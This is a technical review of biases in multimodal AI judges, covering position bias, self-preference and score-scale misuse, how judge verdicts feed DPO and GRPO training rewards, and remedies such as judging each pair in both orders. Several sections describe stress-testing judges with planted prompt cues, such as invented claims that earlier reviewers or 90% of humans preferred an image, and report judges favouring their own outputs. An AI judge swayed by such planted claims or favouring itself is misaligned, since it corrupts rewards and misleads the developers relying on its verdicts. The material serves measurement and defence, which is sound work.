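# Position, self-preference and score-scale biases in multimodal model judges

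## How multimodal judges work and how their verdicts become rewards

A multimodal judge is an AI model that takes in images and text and evaluates the output of another model, or sometimes its own. This output, called the candidate, may be an image, an edited image, a caption or an answer to a question about an image. Developers use judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can decide whether a photograph was edited as instructed. Judges rank models on benchmarks and increasingly also supply training rewards, the numbers that a training algorithm tries to increase. Systematic errors in a judge's verdicts can therefore cause faults in the trained model.

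Some of a judge's errors are unrelated to the quality of the candidates. A judge that compares two candidates may favour one because of where it appears in the query (position bias). A judge may also overrate its own outputs (self-preference) or those of related models (family preference). It may also use a numeric scale badly, for instance by giving nearly every candidate the same score.

### A single judging call

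A query to a judge contains the instruction the candidate had to satisfy, the candidate itself, and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and permitted verdicts. The judge writes a reply, and a script extracts the verdict from it.

When a judge evaluates a generated image, it has no source picture, so it checks the image against the text prompt. For a prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning on a blue door", it looks for both objects, their colours and their arrangement, and also assesses whether the picture looks right. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) describes a judge for this task that follows criteria in its prompt and returns either a score or a ranking of two images. The same model also judges text answers.

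To judge an edited image, a model also needs to see the original, so that it can check whether the edit left the background alone. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) gave each multimodal large language model (MLLM) judge the source image, the editing instruction and the edited image. The judge returned whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 for instruction adherence, editing quality and preservation of detail, which were added to give a score from 3 to 30. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that first writes out its reasoning and then gives two ratings from 0 to 25, one for following the instruction while sparing the rest of the picture and one for visual quality. The final score is the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), so an edit rated 25 and 1 gets 5, whereas a plain average would give it 13.

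When the candidate is a caption or an answer, the image becomes the evidence for judging it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a query, an image and a response and returns a score from 1 to 10. Because the candidate is only text, a judge can produce a plausible score without using the image, and some judges do this.

### Scores, pairs and rankings

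Judges give verdicts in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single candidate. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two candidates or declares a tie. In batch ranking, it puts several candidates in order. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chart with the question "What percentage of workers are not working from home?" Given one answer to this question, a judge might return a 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Given two answers, it might return "B", and given four, it might return "CBAD".

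Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of candidates. Twelve candidates need twelve scores but 66 pairwise comparisons. However, scoring each answer separately may miss small differences between two good answers, and scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge model.

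### From verdict to training signal

Using a judge's verdicts takes the least compute when the generator's weights stay fixed. The generator produces several candidates for one prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Luo and colleagues improved the results of several image editors this way. A developer can also fine-tune the generator on the highest-scoring candidates, so that the judge's preferences influence its weights.

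Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs, each holding a chosen and a rejected output for the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, the generator makes a set of candidates, and the judge sorts them into a chosen list and a rejected list through pairwise comparisons. The judge then scores the candidates individually, and the highest-scoring member of the chosen list is paired with the lowest-scoring member of the rejected list. Standard DPO ignores margins, so a pair that the judge barely separated counts as much as an obvious one. Selecting the extremes makes pairs ordered by chance rarer, but it doesn't correct a bias that the pairwise and pointwise verdicts share.

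The third route keeps the judge inside the training loop. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates a group of outputs from one prompt, gets a reward for each, and reinforces those that did better than the rest of their group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought the method to flow-matching models, a common type of image generator that turns noise into a picture over a series of steps. The advantage of the i-th image, meaning how strongly training should favour or disfavour it, is

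$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of images in the group and r_i is the reward of the i-th image, in this case the judge's score. The denominator is the standard deviation, which *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) defines as the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose four images get scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the image that scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 6 less likely.

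This calculation keeps only the differences within the group. If the judge scores all four images too high by the same amount, the error cancels, but if it overscores just one, all four advantages change. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. The model receives a reward only for the finished image, and the same advantage applies to every step that led to it, so one mistaken verdict affects the whole sequence. To limit the damage, the algorithm caps the influence of any single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty in a run that used a learned human-preference score as its reward, the images lost their variety.

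Luo and colleagues tested judges on 3,072 pairs of image edits that experts had ranked, counting a judge as correct when it gave the preferred edit the higher score. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were correct on 70 to 75% of pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then one of the largest open models, was correct on about 61% overall and fell below chance on whether the edit had preserved the rest of the image. Equal scores count as errors on this measure, so a judge can fall below chance without preferring the wrong edits. When Qwen's scores were used as a reward for training, they failed to give a useful signal. A specialised judge that Luo and colleagues trained did work as a reward, but it learned from scores assigned by GPT-4.1 and may well have picked up some of that model's biases.

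### Bias, noise and disagreement

Here, a judge is biased if its verdict changes when the candidate's quality does not. Huang and colleagues formalize this. Let Q(x) be the quality of a sample x, J(x) the judge's verdict, and T a change to the image or to how the query presents it. If Q(T(x)) = Q(x), then J(T(x)) should equal J(x). For a pair, an order swap asks about the same two candidates with their places exchanged, so if the first candidate won before, the second should win now.

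The hard part is keeping quality fixed. Swapping the order does this automatically, since every pixel and every word of the rubric stays the same, but changes to the image need checking. Huang and colleagues tried ten, including borders, watermarks and stickers, and had people check whether the edit was still intact. Annotators thought one change, a magnified inset of the edited region, altered the edit at least slightly in 11 of 30 cases, compared with none of 30 for a control image with no visible change. The researchers therefore left the inset out of their totals. Self-preference is even harder to isolate because, as Zheng and colleagues noted, it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also making it better or worse.

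Retest noise is the change in a judge's output when exactly the same query is submitted twice, and it can be large even with the randomness setting at zero. Huang and colleagues repeated 200 queries per judge and found a noise floor for instruction adherence of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale for kimi-k2.5 and about 1.4 points for gemini-3.5-flash. Without such a baseline, noise is easy to mistake for bias. For example, telling gemini-3.5-flash which model had produced an edit moved its rating by 1.78 points on average, but the noise floor from re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG was 1.75.

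Direction also distinguishes noise from bias. Noise pushes scores up as often as down, so averaging over many queries shrinks it but leaves a consistent bias in place. When Huang and colleagues added to the prompt a made-up note that earlier reviewers had rated the edit very highly, all five of their main judges raised their instruction-adherence ratings, by 0.24 to 0.45 points on average. The shift for gemini-3.5-flash, 0.44 points, is well below the random variation in its score on a single query, but over thousands of training rewards the variation would mostly average out and the shift would remain.

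Bias is distinct from disagreement with humans. A judge that cannot read small text in a picture will disagree with people about it, but this error need not be a bias. A judge that adds a point to every score is biased, yet its ranking of the candidates can still match the human ranking perfectly. Human labels are also noisy. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), three people compared 80 pairs of text answers, and on average each person matched the majority verdict only 71.7% of the time.

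Agreement with humans, invariance to irrelevant changes and stability under order swaps need separate tests. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly invariant. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured whether scores fall when they should. They replaced the image in a question-answering task with a black rectangle and recorded how much of the possible drop in score each judge made, from 0 for no drop to 1 for a drop to the minimum. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.912 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.192. On harmless transformations of the image, which should not change the score, their invariance was similar, at 0.889 and 0.867 out of 1. An invariance test alone would not have shown that GPT-5.1 barely lowered its scores when the image was removed.

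Stability under order swaps does not follow from the other two properties either. Huang and colleagues ranked five judges on three measures: (1) invariance, (2) how little their agreement with humans changed when irrelevant cues appeared, and (3) stability. Qwen3.5-plus came second on the first two and last on stability, while gemini-3.5-flash came last on invariance and first on stability. Across the measures, 8 of 20 pairwise orderings of the judges reversed, and unrelated measures would reverse about 10. Five judges are too few to estimate the exact relationship well, but enough to rule out using one of these measures as a stand-in for the others.

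### Origins

Both the practice and the worries about it come from text. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts after an order swap in only 65.0% of cases, and an early Claude model in 23.8%. GPT-4 and Claude also favoured their own answers more than humans did, while GPT-3.5 did not, and Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to tell whether self-preference was real. Wang and colleagues measured what amounts to the reversal rate, the share of pairs for which an order swap changes the verdict on the candidates. For GPT-4 it was 46.3% when the two chatbots were close in quality and 5.0% when one was clearly weaker, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order.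 Text models have improved since. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger size and longer reasoning greatly reduce sensitivity to position, but it tests answer options and passages of text, so it is unclear how far the improvement carries over to judging.

Chen and colleagues extended this work to images in 2024 with a benchmark that compared eleven models' judgments with human annotations on material from fourteen datasets, using pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking. GPT-4V, the strongest judge of that generation, agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs, excluding ties, but its pointwise scores correlated with human scores at only 0.49. Across six repeats of each query, it gave the same pairwise verdict more than half the time for only 67.5% of items. The researchers also identified position bias and self-preference, which they called egocentric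 bias, as problems. LLaVA, an open model, copied the order "ABCD" from its prompt in 88.2% of batch rankings, and GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while Gemini did not. For future work, they singled out position bias and the tendency to give nearly everything a high score. Newer systems have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are only of historical interest.

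## Position bias in pairwise image and answer comparisons

The basic measure of position bias is the reversal rate, the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge receives edit X as Image A and edit Y as Image B, and answers "A", which selects X. If it answers "A" again after the swap, it selects Y. So in a forced choice, where ties aren't allowed, the winner changes exactly when the letter stays the same.

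### What a reversal rate measures

A simple model shows what the reversal rate depends on. Let q₁ and q₂ be how highly the judge rates the first and second candidates it sees, and let b be a fixed bonus for whichever comes first. The judge names the first candidate when

$$q_1 - q_2 + b > 0$$

After the swap, the judge picks the first slot again when q₂ − q₁ + b > 0. Both conditions hold exactly when the gap between q₁ and q₂ is smaller than b, so the reversal rate is the share of pairs that the judge rates less than b apart. The same judge will therefore have a high reversal rate on closely matched pairs and a low one on lopsided pairs, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 tests on text answers. Reversal rates from two benchmarks are comparable only if their pairs are about equally close.

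Noise also causes reversals. A judge that picks a slot at random for every query, with equal probability, picks the same slot in both orders half the time, so its reversal rate is 50% despite having no slot preference. If it also declares ties at random with probability t, the rate drops to (1 − t)²/2, because a reversal requires a winner in both queries. A raw rate near 50% is therefore weak evidence of position bias. It doesn't rule out position bias either, since a judge that decides half the pairs on their content and picks the first slot in all the others also has a 50% reversal rate.

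Two further measurements help to tell these cases apart. One is the retest noise. The other is how the reversed pairs divide between the slots. Four imaginary judges in a forced choice show how the three numbers work together:

| Imaginary judge | Winner changes after a swap | Winner changes on an identical repeat | Reversed pairs won by the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every query | 50% | 50% | 50% |
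| Reacts to irrelevant details, always in the same way | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Decides half the pairs on content, names the first slot in the rest | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always names the first slot | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Testers can easily overlook the second judge in the table because most of them switch off random word sampling. A model will then usually repeat its answer to an identical query, even if it barely favoured that answer. Swapping the pair creates a new query, however, and a tiny difference in the input can tip a close verdict either way. If verdicts rarely change when the same query is repeated, that rules out the first judge but not the second. Only the last two judges in the table favour a slot.

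### Edited images

Before 2026, researchers testing image-editing judges rarely examined whether the order of the images affected the verdict. Huang and colleagues found one earlier study that reported a position effect, for a single judge and in an appendix, and another that shuffled the order without measuring its effect. Their own benchmark, EditJudgeBias, measures whether verdicts change when the order is swapped and when the same comparison is repeated.

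It contains 1,196 edits from five public benchmarks, which form only three independent collections because some share images or editing prompts. Huang and colleagues tested thirteen cues that should not affect a verdict, including the order swap. Two others are in the prompt (a made-up report of other reviewers' opinions and the name of the model that produced the edit). Six change the whole picture or add something to it (saturation, brightness, a warm filter, a watermark, a black border and a band of text). The last four relate to the edited region (a caption describing the edit, a red box around the region, a magnified inset of it and a sticker placed away from it). Re-saved JPEGs and repeated queries served as controls.

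For the pairwise test, the researchers assembled 616 pairs, each with two edits of the same picture made from the same instruction. Human raters had a clear preference in 438 of the pairs. Each judge could answer A, B or tie. Four of the five judges were general models, and the fifth was VIEScore, a published set of judging instructions that they ran on GPT-4o. They set the sampling temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

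The stability measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdicts agree after the order is swapped, meaning that A becomes B, B becomes A, and a tie stays a tie. The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy against human preferences when it saw each pair in only one order, excluding pairs it called ties.

| Judge | Stability | Verdict changed after a swap, ties included | Accuracy in one order |
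|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.899 | 10% | 88.5% |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.846 | 15% | 84.5% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 0.796 | 20% | 87.8% |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | 0.688 | 31% | 72.6% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 0.352 | 65% | 49.9% |

Qwen3.5-plus is the extreme case. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of its decisions, while an identical repeat reversed 10.5%. It declared ties in about 2% of comparisons in a single order, so a judge choosing at random with the same tie rate would have reversed about 48% of decisions, on swaps and repeats alike. With some 600 pairs, 60.9% is too far above 48% to be chance. The low repeat rate is also evidence against chance. Qwen3.5-plus gave fairly steady answers, but they depended more on an image's position than on the edit. Its accuracy in one order was no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the reversed decisions went mostly to the first image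 or the second, so the direction of the preference is unknown.

For this judge, 35.2% of pairs were stable and 60.9% reversed, which leaves 3.9% unaccounted for. These are probably pairs that got a winner in one order and a tie in the other, which count as unstable even though the win didn't switch to the opposite candidate. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues never define a reversal explicitly, but another of their results supports it. In identical repeats with a sixth judge, 1.2% of verdicts reversed, while 2.2% changed in some way (a consistency rate of 0.978).

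Calling ties can also raise a judge's stability score, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect 1. Gemini-3.5-flash named no winner in about 16% of single-order queries, compared with about 2% for kimi-k2.5. If only pairs with the same winner in both orders count, gpt-5.5 comes first with 81%, followed by kimi-k2.5 with 79% and gemini-3.5-flash with 77%. Much of Gemini's lead in stability therefore comes from how often it calls ties.

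Across the five judges, identical repeats reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of decisions, and every judge reversed more often after a swap than on a repeat. Position therefore affected all of them, though the size of the effect varied widely. The sixth judge, the open model qwen3-vl-32b-instruct, reversed 45.5% of 578 verdicts after a swap. Its 1.2% reversal rate on repeats rules out random choice, which the swap figure alone would not. The model could still resemble the second hypothetical judge in the table, whose verdicts depend on irrelevant details, or the third, which has a real preference for a slot.

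Pairwise verdicts also shifted when the prompt included an invented claim that 90% of human evaluators had preferred one of the two images. That image won more often under all five judges. The researchers chose the favoured side at random to separate this effect from position bias. When the claim favoured the edit that people had rejected, the judges' agreement with humans fell by 19.2 to 28.6 percentage points; when it favoured the edit that people had preferred, agreement rose by 4.2 to 25.5 points. A sticker or a band of text tended to count against a candidate, whereas extra saturation, the warm filter and the watermark made little difference. Some of these cues do change numeric scores, so a cue can affect a judge's scores but have little effect on its comparisons.

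### Graphic design

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on posters, logos, flyers and similar designs. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography, colour harmony and visual hierarchy. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, and each prompt gave six pairs of outputs, for a total of 4,320 pairs. Six open models judged every pair in both orders, with random sampling switched off, and had to name a winner each time.

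Zhu and colleagues define the position-bias rate as the share of pairs for which a judge chose the same letter in both orders. This equals the reversal rate because the judges could not declare ties. The second column of figures below shows how often a judge agreed with the majority of designers on pairs where it preferred the same item in both orders. The last column shows overall agreement, with half credit for each reversed pair.

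| Judge | Reversal rate | Agreement on consistent pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87% | 66% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 63% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 61% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 57% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 55% | 52.8% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the reversed verdicts to position rather than content. This is plausible for the first three models, whose reversal rates are well above the 50% that random choice would produce. It does not follow for the other three. Their rates are close to 50%, and even when their two verdicts agreed, they matched the designers only 55 to 57% of the time. Judges with little idea which design is better would produce roughly these results whether or not they favored one slot. Zhu and colleagues write that the models with high rates default to Image A, but they do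 not report how the reversed pairs divided between the slots. For the last three models, that count would settle whether position determined the reversed verdicts.

The low agreement has other causes. Half credit for reversals pulls the overall figure towards 50%. Kimi-VL-A3B, for example, received half a point on 87% of pairs regardless of which image the designers preferred. The designers often disagreed, splitting three to two on 47% of pairs. The benchmark's three specialised scoring models rate one image at a time and so cannot have an order effect, but they agreed with the designers on 49.9 to 54.3% of pairs, about the same as the pairwise judges, so removing position bias would not by itself make the pairwise models good judges of design.

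The judges with the highest reversal rates were the most accurate on the pairs where they were consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the six models. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a more cautious judge falls back on Image A more often but perceives more when it does commit itself. The simple slot-bonus model could also explain the result, because a judge with a large bonus is consistent only on pairs with a very obvious difference, which are easier to get right. Kimi-VL-A3B was consistent on just 13% of pairs, so its 66% accuracy there may reflect how easy those pairs were more than how well it judges design.

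The reversal rate fell from 78% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 46% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but overall agreement barely changed. The 32B version is also the sixth judge in EditJudgeBias, where its rate was 45.5%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different kinds of pairs and only one allowed ties.

Reversal rates also depended on the criterion. Every model reversed least often when asked which design had better overall aesthetics, with rates from 28% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 79% for Kimi-VL-A3B. Zhu and colleagues write that abstract criteria such as colour harmony and mood consistently produced the most position bias in every model. Their figures don't support this for the two models with the lowest rates. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed 66% of verdicts on whether the colours matched the brief, a fairly concrete question, against 46%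 on colour harmony and 40% on mood. Gemma-3-27B shows the same pattern, at 54%, 37% and 35%.

### Pairs of answers

When a judge compares two answers about a picture, it receives one image and both answers, and swapping the candidates changes only the order of the text. Recent evidence on this case is scarce because the 2023 tests involved no images and the models in the 2024 tests are obsolete.

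Accuracy on answer pairs is not enough to measure position bias. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with human preferences on material from fourteen datasets. On answers about charts, excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with people on 49.5% of pairs and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 51.3%. If the better answers are evenly divided between the slots, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50%, as would one that could not read the chart and guessed. Both models did much better on other material, averaging 72% and 67%, so they were clearly weaker on charts, but only an order swap with a repeat-query baseline could show whether they favored a slot when unsure.

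Position bias is harder to test when the answers being judged are about a sequence of images, because the order of the images is part of the question. If the question is whether a door opened before or after a person entered, shuffling the frames changes the correct answer. A clean test has to keep the frames in order and swap only the candidate answers. Among recent work on order biases, Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of judging answers about image sequences, *Order Matters* by Ianaro and colleagues.

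It is still unclear whether position bias is stronger for image pairs or answer pairs. GPT-4's 2023 reversal rate on closely matched text answers is similar to those of the larger open models on designs, but the models, pairs and rules on ties all differ. A fair comparison would test the same judge on both tasks, using pairs that people find equally hard to choose between. One reason to expect a difference is that a model must divide its visual attention between two candidate images, while two answers to the same question share a single image.

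### Proposed causes

This competition between images is the best-studied explanation. A model receives an image as a long series of tokens, the units in which it processes input, and places them in the same sequence as the text tokens. Most models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The representation of the second image can therefore include information from the first, but not the reverse.

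*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studied position bias in question answering, not judging. The team selected questions whose answers do not depend on the order of the images, shuffled the images several times and compared the most accurate run with the least accurate. Nearly 30% of answers differed between the two runs for most of the open models, and about 25% for GPT-4o. These figures overstate the effect of a typical shuffle because they compare only the best and worst runs.

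The researchers tested the effect of position by giving models between 5 and 20 unrelated pictures and asking the same question about each, such as how many cats it contained. The open models did best on the last pictures. With ten pictures, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose from 51.8% on the first to 59.7% on the last. With twenty, it rose from 36.8% to 50.2%, so its accuracy on the first picture was barely above the 34.5% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o did well at both ends and worse in the middle. The gap between positions grew with the number of pictures, which suggests that it may be smaller for a judge that sees only two candidates and perhaps a source image.

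Tian and colleagues then changed the attention rule, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Accuracy became more even across positions when they let every image draw on every other, and also when they cut the images off from each other. Both changes lowered overall accuracy, probably because the models weren't trained that way. A blend of the usual rule and the two-way rule avoided this loss. For Idefics2, an open model, the blend reduced the share of answers that differed between the best and worst runs from 41.6% to 12.4% on one benchmark and slightly raised its average accuracy. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed judges.

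Applying these results to judging requires an inference that may not hold, because a judge that sees one image less clearly won't necessarily rate it lower. If the judge overlooks details in the first image, it may miss a botched hand, which helps that candidate, or a correctly rendered sign, which hurts it. Uneven perception could therefore cause many verdicts to reverse when the images are swapped, without a consistent preference for either position. Some other factor must be involved when a judge nearly always picks the first image.

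The image's position relative to the text also affects models' answers. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions, moving the image but keeping the options in the same order. Zhang read the probability of each option letter directly, so random sampling did not affect the results. Moving the image from the start to just before the question changed 4.2% of answers, moving it between the question and the options changed 18.5%, and moving it to the end changed 41.0%. Accuracy fell from 70.8% with the image first to 52.2% with it last. The four Qwen models lost about 10 points, while the other three lost about 30. The effect was similar in size when the models assessed each option separately with a yes-or-no question, so competition between the options cannot explain it.

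This is also question answering, and it is even less closely related to position bias, because Zhang moved a block of images relative to the text, whereas an order swap exchanges two candidates without changing the layout. His results do show that the layout of a prompt can change many answers. Two teams that test the same judge may well measure different reversal rates if one puts the images before the rubric and the other puts them after it.

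The letters are another possible cause. In both EditJudgeBias and TASTE the first image is always Image A, so a tendency to write "A" can't be distinguished from a preference for the first image. Zhang separated the two for multiple-choice options by reassigning the letters while keeping the options in place. The same could be done for pairs of images by labelling the first one B in half the queries.

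Finally, a judge may learn its position preference in training. If the better candidate came first in most of the training comparisons, choosing the first slot would usually have been correct. This explanation is plausible and would account for a preference with a definite direction, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested it. A preference for the first slot learned from text might also carry over to images, as judging skill may. Ko and colleagues trained their judge on about 1,000 written comparisons of text answers, with no images, and in one version its agreement with people on multimodal answer pairs rose from 52.6% to 65.0%. An inexpensive experiment could use a training set of that size to train two copies of a judge on the same comparisons, one with the winners evenly divided between the slots and one with most of them first, and then compare their reversal rates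 on images.

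## Judging each pair in both orders

Testers can reduce the effect of position bias by randomizing the order of each pair, or by querying the judge in both orders and combining the two verdicts. The rules for combining verdicts differ mainly in how they handle conflicts. Some discard the pair, some record a tie, and some consider how strongly the judge preferred each candidate. Developers who train their own judge can also show it every training pair in both orders, so that it is less likely to learn to favor one position.

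### A judge with a first-slot bonus

A small extension of the slot-bonus model shows what each remedy does. Let d be how much more highly the judge rates candidate A than candidate B, and let b again be the first-slot bonus. A logistic judge chooses with some randomness:

$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d + b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

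Suppose A is slightly better, with d = 0.2, and the bonus is b = 0.8. The judge picks A 73% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. Without the bonus, it would pick A 55% of the time in either position.

### Random order

If A comes first in a random half of the queries, it wins 54% of all queries, close to the 55% it would win with a judge that gave no position bonus. Over many pairs, randomizing the order therefore removes systematic position bias from a win rate without requiring extra queries. According to Huang and colleagues, the image-editing benchmark GEditBench v2 uses this method.

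The individual labels are as noisy as before. The judge in the example picks whichever candidate came first in 69% of queries, and a coin toss decided which came first. This noise matters little when comparing two generators over thousands of prompts, but it matters a lot when deciding which of two particular images is better.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries. If each verdict is worth half a point, A's expected share in the example is again 54%, but the result for each pair has about 14% less variance than with two queries whose orders are drawn independently. For estimating a win rate between two generators, it may still be better to use the second query on a new prompt, especially if the generators' relative quality varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

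### The strict and lenient rules

The strict rule keeps a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders. Huang and colleagues take this rule from MT-Bench, the 2023 text benchmark. In the example, A wins both queries with probability 0.73 × 0.35, or 26%, and B wins both with probability 0.27 × 0.65, or 17%, so the rule keeps 43% of such pairs and discards 57%. Most of this loss occurs because the pair is close, since a judge with no bonus would still contradict itself on 49.5% of such pairs.

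Among the pairs that survive, the bonus cancels out. The odds that A rather than B won both queries are

$$e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$$

which does not depend on b. With d = 0.2, A wins 60% of the retained pairs, compared with 55% for a single query to an unbiased judge. Demanding the same answer twice thus exaggerates the difference between the candidates.

The strict rule discards more pairs when random sampling is switched off. In this example, the judge's more likely answer is the first slot in both orders, so its verdicts always conflict and the rule discards every such pair.

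The lenient rule decides some additional pairs when the judge can declare ties. If the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, that winner is kept. If it picks opposite winners in the two orders, the pair remains undecided. Huang and colleagues applied both rules to the verdicts in EditJudgeBias. In the table, coverage is the share of pairs for which a rule produces a winner, and accuracy is agreement with human preferences on those pairs.

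| Judge | Coverage, one order | Coverage, lenient | Coverage, strict | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, lenient | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 92.7% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 83.6% | 85.2% | 76.7% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 97.7% | 81.3% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o) | 94.3% | 68.0% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
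| qwen3.5-plus | 98.1% | 34.0% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 34.4% | 36.7% |

For four of the judges, the strict rule raised measured accuracy but lowered coverage. It did this by removing pairs that were harder than the ones it kept, without correcting any verdicts. If coverage and accuracy refer to the same pairs, the figures imply that the judges' single-order verdicts on the removed pairs were right only 52 to 66% of the time. This is expected, because when a judge picks opposite winners in the two orders, exactly one verdict agrees with the human preference. Accuracy on these pairs is therefore 50% when averaged over both orders, and removing them raises overall accuracy as long as the judge does better than 50% on the rest.

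The same arithmetic lowered qwen3.5-plus's accuracy from 49.9% to 36.7%, because the model was wrong on most of the pairs where it was consistent. Roughly 140 consistent pairs had a human preference, and with that many, chance would rarely produce a result this far below one half. Huang and colleagues do not explain the result. A judge that reliably preferred the wrong property, such as how little an image had changed, would behave this way.

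A judge can give consistent verdicts across both orders and still be wrong, because swapping the order can expose only biases tied to position. If a judge marks down any image with a sticker on it, it makes the same mistake in both orders because the sticker moves with the image.

A fairer comparison of the rules counts each undecided pair as half a point, the expected score from a coin toss. Gpt-5.5 then scores about 82% with one order, 82% with the strict rule and 83% with the lenient rule. Kimi-k2.5 drops from 87% with one order to 84% with either rule, presumably because its verdicts happened to be better in the original order than in the swapped order. The lenient rule does best for the judges that call more ties. It raised gemini-3.5-flash's coverage above that of a single order because the second query settled some pairs that the first had left tied.

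### Recording a conflict as a tie

Leaderboards cannot easily discard half their comparisons, so some count conflicting verdicts as a tie. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to rank models that edit images or combine several pictures into one. The judge sees each pair twice, with the images swapped, and has to name a winner each time. A model gets a win if both verdicts select its image, and each model gets half a win if the verdicts conflict. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order, but the protocol does not depend on the judge doing so.

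GenArena then fits a rating R to each model so that the ratings best explain the wins and half-wins. The probability that model i beats model j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

In the logistic example, A's expected score is 54%, the same as under random order. That is a lead of about 30 rating points, compared with 35 under an unbiased judge. If the bonus were 3 instead of 0.8, the lead would shrink to 6 points. A strong slot preference therefore narrows the rating gaps between models. The expected ranking stays the same, but telling the models apart takes many more comparisons.

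The problem may be substantial in GenArena, because its main judge is a compressed version of Qwen3-VL-32B, which reversed about 46% of its verdicts in both EditJudgeBias and TASTE. If the judge reversed as often on GenArena's pairs, nearly half the comparisons would end as ties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a tie can mean either that the images are about equally good or that position swayed the judge, but the final score does not distinguish between the two.

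They did not let the judge declare ties itself because a tie option made it less accurate in a test on human-labelled image edits. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, the judge with a tie option called 38 to 39% ties and picked the human winner in only 54.9%. When it had to choose, it picked the human winner in 83.9%. Part of this gain is automatic, since a tie counts as an error and a guess is right half the time. Deciding each tie by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 74%. The remaining 10 points suggest that the judge could often identify the better edit in pairs it had called ties.

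*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) ranks text-to-image models on a constantly renewed stream of prompts. To assess how well images match their prompts, a judge based on Qwen3.5 compares each pair in both orders. The system combines the two verdicts into a win for either image or a tie, and presumably counts conflicting verdicts as ties. Order doesn't affect the two other leaderboards, for perceptual quality and aesthetics, because specialised models rate each image separately.

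The system compares two models on a batch of 15 prompts before it updates their ratings. Model A's win rate in the batch is

$$p_A = \frac{w_A + 0.5\,\tau}{N}$$

where w_A is the number of wins for A, τ the number of ties and N the number of valid comparisons. A wins the batch if p_A exceeds 0.58 and loses it if p_A falls below 0.42. Anything in between is a tied batch, which moves both ratings 5% of the way towards their midpoint.

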